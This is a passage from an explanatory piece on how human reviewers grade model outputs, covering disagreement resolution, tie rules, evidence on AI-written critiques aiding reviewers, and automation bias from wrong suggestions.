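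Written reasons make it easier to resolve a disagreement. Suppose one reviewer passes a bill-splitting function that returns the text "enter at least one person", and another fails it. If the first reviewer didn't notice that the function returns text instead of raising an error, a second look may settle the matter. If both noticed but understood "a clear error" differently, the criterion is ambiguous, and someone should reword it and rescore the other outputs it affected. After the discussion, each reviewer should record a new verdict separately, as the researchers in TASTE did, so that any remaining disagreement stays visible.

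Reviewers also need a rule for ties before they see the cases, or they may choose whichever rule gives the result they want. The right rule depends on how much harm each error would do. SWE-Gym-Verified repairs or removes a task even if only one of the two models confirms the fault, which is sensible because losing a good training task does little harm. A hospital can't drop a patient's summary, but it could ask a third clinician to decide, or treat a tie as a fail and have someone rewrite the summary.

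### Do AI critiques help reviewers?

A model's critique can point out faults that a reviewer would miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read such critiques. For code, *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compared people, a critic model and teams of both. The teams found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. OpenAI's engineers had similar help when they audited SWE-Bench Pro, but formed their own view first.

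However, wrong suggestions can badly mislead people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

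These experiments are several years old, and current models write better critiques. Anchoring is still just as much of a concern, because reviewers may trust a critic more when it is usually right. The results may also differ because of what people saw. Reviewers can check a critique that quotes a line of code, but they can copy a suggested rating without checking anything.

It therefore seems best to record the reviewer's own verdict first, then show specific criticisms without a score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before relying on an AI suggestion, including having them decide first. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although people liked the most effective designs least.

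Reviewers may still stop looking once they have checked everything on the critic's list. A developer can measure this by planting faults that the critique doesn't mention, then comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the critique.
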